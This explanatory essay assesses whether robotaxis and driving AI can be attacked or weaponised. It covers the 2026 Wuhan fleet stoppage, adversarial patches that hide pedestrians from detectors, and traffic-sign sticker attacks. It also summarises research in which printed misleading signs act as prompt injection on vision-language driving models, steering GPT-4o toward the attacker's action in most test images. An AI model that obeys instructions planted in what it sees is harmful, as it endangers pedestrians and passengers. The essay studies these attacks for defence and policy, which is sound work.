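On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and their passengers were afraid to get out with traffic passing on both sides. The Standard, citing local media, reported that some people were stuck for nearly two hours. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) reports that emergency-call functions failed in some cars and that other vehicles rear-ended stopped robotaxis.

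The most detailed explanation, which is unofficial, comes from 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made each car stop where it was. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause by late July. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not done so in September, after service had resumed in some outlying districts. None of these reports suggests that an attack was the cause.

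The Wuhan stoppage matters for security because so many cars failed at once. The software error behind the school bus recall also affected a whole fleet, but those cars made their mistakes one at a time, as each met a bus. If the unofficial explanation for the stoppage is right, an attacker who cut the same connection could have stranded the same passengers and caused the same rear-end collisions without tampering with any of the cars.

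The Wuhan stoppage is good evidence that someone could disrupt a whole fleet at once, but very weak evidence that someone could drive the cars at people, which would be much harder. The cars stopped because their own software was designed to stop them, and losing a signal was enough to trigger it. To steer them, an attacker would have to send commands that each car accepted, or change the software on board.

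Chinese regulators suspended new robotaxi licences in April in response, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, and resumed issuing them after an industry-wide review. 凤凰网 reported that a draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance safely by itself. This requirement would presumably rule out stopping in a fast lane.

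### Patterns that hide people from detectors

A detector finds people by matching visual patterns it learned in training, and a specially computed image, called an adversarial patch, can disrupt that matching. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that an early patch reduced the share of people a detector found from 100% to 26.4% on the same pictures.

Recent patches look even more powerful in tests on photographs. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tuned patches separately for eight open detectors. The patches cut each detector's average precision from 100 on unaltered photographs to between 1 and 28. The team also printed patches for volunteers to wear and reported high success rates, but they used no vehicle and the camera was only 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. A car at 25 mph covers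 1.5 metres in about an eighth of a second, so it could not stop in time even if it detected the person.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that average precision exaggerates the danger of patch attacks. If a patch makes the detector draw three small boxes on a person instead of one large one, the score drops sharply, but a car would still brake for the boxes. They therefore count an attack as successful only if the detector completely misses at least one person in the image. By this measure, their patches succeeded in just over half of the images from seven driving datasets, on detectors the patches had not been tuned for. In a similar comparison, patches of random noise succeeded in about a fifth.

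Cao and colleagues also tried a patch on the road. They filmed with a phone from inside a car as it approached a standing person at about 7 km/h, starting 20 metres away, and then ran open detectors on the video. One detector failed to detect the person for 2.3 continuous seconds, over roughly the last four metres. With patches from three earlier studies, the longest gap was 0.4 seconds.

The approach lasted about ten seconds, so the detector must have found the person at least occasionally before that gap. At 7 km/h a car can stop in little more than a metre. A car that kept track of the person would have had plenty of room to stop, but one that stopped tracking them after a few missed frames might have driven on. The experiment doesn't show which would happen, because the researchers tested a detector and not the car's own driving system.

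Lidar makes this kind of attack harder because a printed pattern doesn't change the shape of the body that the laser pulses hit. Tesla's cars don't have lidar, so they lack that protection. The victim also has to wear the patch, which is a practical obstacle to using it as a weapon.

### Why attacks often fail on production cars

Attacks on traffic signs are the best test of how well laboratory results carry over to real cars, because researchers have tried them on production models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production models from popular brands, using stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from the cars' recognition systems.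 Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

One attack did succeed every time against one car's recognition of one type of sign, so the low average is no guarantee for any particular model. Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory explains much of the difference. Once these systems have recognised a sign, they remember it until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the camera at every moment when it might recognise the sign. If a sticker works 90% of the time and the car gets 20 independent chances, the probability of hiding the sign throughout is

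0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign. A fake that fools the car only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, and the car then keeps the false sign in memory.

These were driver-assistance systems and the targets were signs, so the percentages don't apply to robotaxis or pedestrians. A pedestrian moves, so a car can't safely assume she is still where it last detected her, but tracking her gives it some of the same protection.

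### Written signs that mislead driving models

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which reason in words about camera images. Because these models can read, text in the scene can influence them as if it were an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) added misleading signs to street images, including scenes of a car waiting at a crosswalk while people cross. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL, neither of which is recent. They then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car while another robot blocked its path.

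The table gives the share of images for which the model chose the action the attacker wanted. The researchers had not used these street images to design the signs.

| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street images | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Street images | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot car, sign at the side | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
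| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign at the side | InternVL | 17% | 42% |

GPT-4o was more vulnerable than InternVL, and Burbano and colleagues suggest this is because it reads text better. In one case, it generated a command for the robot to move forward even though its written reasoning included the risk of a collision. InternVL selected the action the attacker wanted in a third of the street images when no sign was present, so it was unfit to drive even without an attack.

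The researchers assumed that an attacker would know the general instructions given to the car's model, which might be hard to find out for a commercial system. The signs have to be legible, so bystanders could notice them, although the attack also worked in Chinese and Spanish. Such a sign would endanger whoever happened to be crossing, so choosing the place and moment would be easier than choosing the victim.

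Developers can't solve the problem by making the software ignore all text, because drivers have to obey some signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports tests on edited street images in which a model treated an advertisement as an instruction to turn right but drove on past a genuine "Road Closed" sign. The model disregarded the advertisement when a defence first judged whether the text was relevant.

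An attacker with access to the car's online services might insert text into the model's instructions. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that a short inserted phrase could make a driving model's behaviour collapse in a benchmark test. The phrase told the model to answer with nonsense, so the test showed that an attacker could disrupt the model, but not that they could control where a car would go.

None of these experiments involved a commercial robotaxi. Waymo said in December 2025 that its driving model includes a vision-language component and another that combines camera, lidar and radar data. A misleading sign would also have to overcome the evidence from the second component, and no outsider has published a test of whether it could.

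### Robotaxis in ordinary crimes

People have already used robotaxis in crimes without hacking them. Paul (2026), in *Police can't find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo*, reports that a man stole clothes from a San Francisco yoga studio and escaped in a Waymo. The car had about 29 cameras, but police had not identified him nearly six months later. Waymo had deleted the interior footage before investigators filed a search warrant, and the man had probably ordered the ride with a stolen phone or a disposable account. In a similar case in Los Angeles, police switched on their emergency lights and the Waymo pulled over with the suspect inside.

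In 2014 an internal FBI report, obtained by the *Guardian*, warned that a self-driving car would free a criminal's hands for tasks such as shooting at pursuers. In San Mateo, California, two 15-year-olds fired toy guns from the windows of a moving Waymo. The car continued along its route to a car park, where police were waiting, according to АвтоВзгляд's *Беспилотное такси доставило пьяных подростков прямо к полиции*. *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Waymo called the police in September 2026 about two passengers who were handling an assault rifle. The passengers did not use the car to hit anyone in either incident.

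### What governments have required

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) lists the theft of sensitive data and the remote manipulation of vehicles as threats. The rule covers automated driving software and the systems that connect a car to the outside world. The restrictions apply to software from model year 2027 and to connection hardware from model year 2030.

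The bureau did not cite a case in which anyone had manipulated a car in this way. The rule restricts software by its origin, so it does not protect against flaws in American software or against someone who steals an American company's credentials. It applies only to passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds, although a heavy truck can do far more damage in a crowd. The bureau planned a separate rule for trucks and buses.

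United Nations Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, requires manufacturers to assess and manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. The threats it lists include attacks on company servers and on software updates, the two that matter most for a fleet. In the United States, NHTSA's 2022 guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary, but California requires companies to certify that their driverless cars can detect and respond to intrusions and false commands.

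### Automated cars compared with human attackers

Attackers have killed many people by manually driving vehicles into crowds. In Nice in July 2016, a man in a rented lorry killed 86 people, and in New Orleans on January 1, 2025, a man in a rented pickup killed 14. Neither man needed any technical skill beyond driving, and such attacks will remain possible for as long as people can drive cars themselves.

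A robotaxi in working order is a poor weapon by comparison. A passenger can choose a destination but can't make the car speed up or mount the pavement, and its planning software heavily penalises collisions. This caution can endanger passengers. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo in January and threatened to kill the three people inside. The car stayed where it was for about six minutes because he was standing close to it, and Waymo's staff refused to direct it away.

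Automatic braking, a simpler form of automation, may already have saved lives in a ramming attack. After a man drove a stolen lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, German media reported that the lorry's automatic brakes had stopped it after 70 to 80 metres. In many cars, however, a driver can override automatic braking by pressing the accelerator hard. Level 2 systems also leave the driver in control, so they do little to stop someone determined to hit people.

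The case that automation makes attacks easier depends on takeover. A remote attacker would not have to be present, and so would not risk being shot or arrested at the scene. The crash might pass for a malfunction at first. Most importantly, the attacker might control many cars at once, whereas a human driver can use only one. The expected harm per year is roughly

attacks per year × cars per attack × harm per car

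If each car did equal damage, an attack with 100 cars once a century would do as much harm on average as an attack with one car every year. Nobody has a sound basis for estimating how often the larger attack would happen. The braking that makes a robotaxi a poor weapon offers little protection against such an attack, because an intruder who could rewrite the driving software could also disable it.

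On balance, automation seems to make ramming harder for now. Human drivers have repeatedly carried out such attacks with ordinary vehicles, while taking over an automated car for one would require rare skills and has no confirmed precedent. That could change as fleets grow, because an attacker could take over more cars with the same effort.

There may also be no confirmed case because companies have not noticed or admitted one. Signs of a takeover would be in the car's logs, which the operator holds. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to report to the approval authorities at least once a year on the attacks they have detected, but it does not require anyone to publish those reports.
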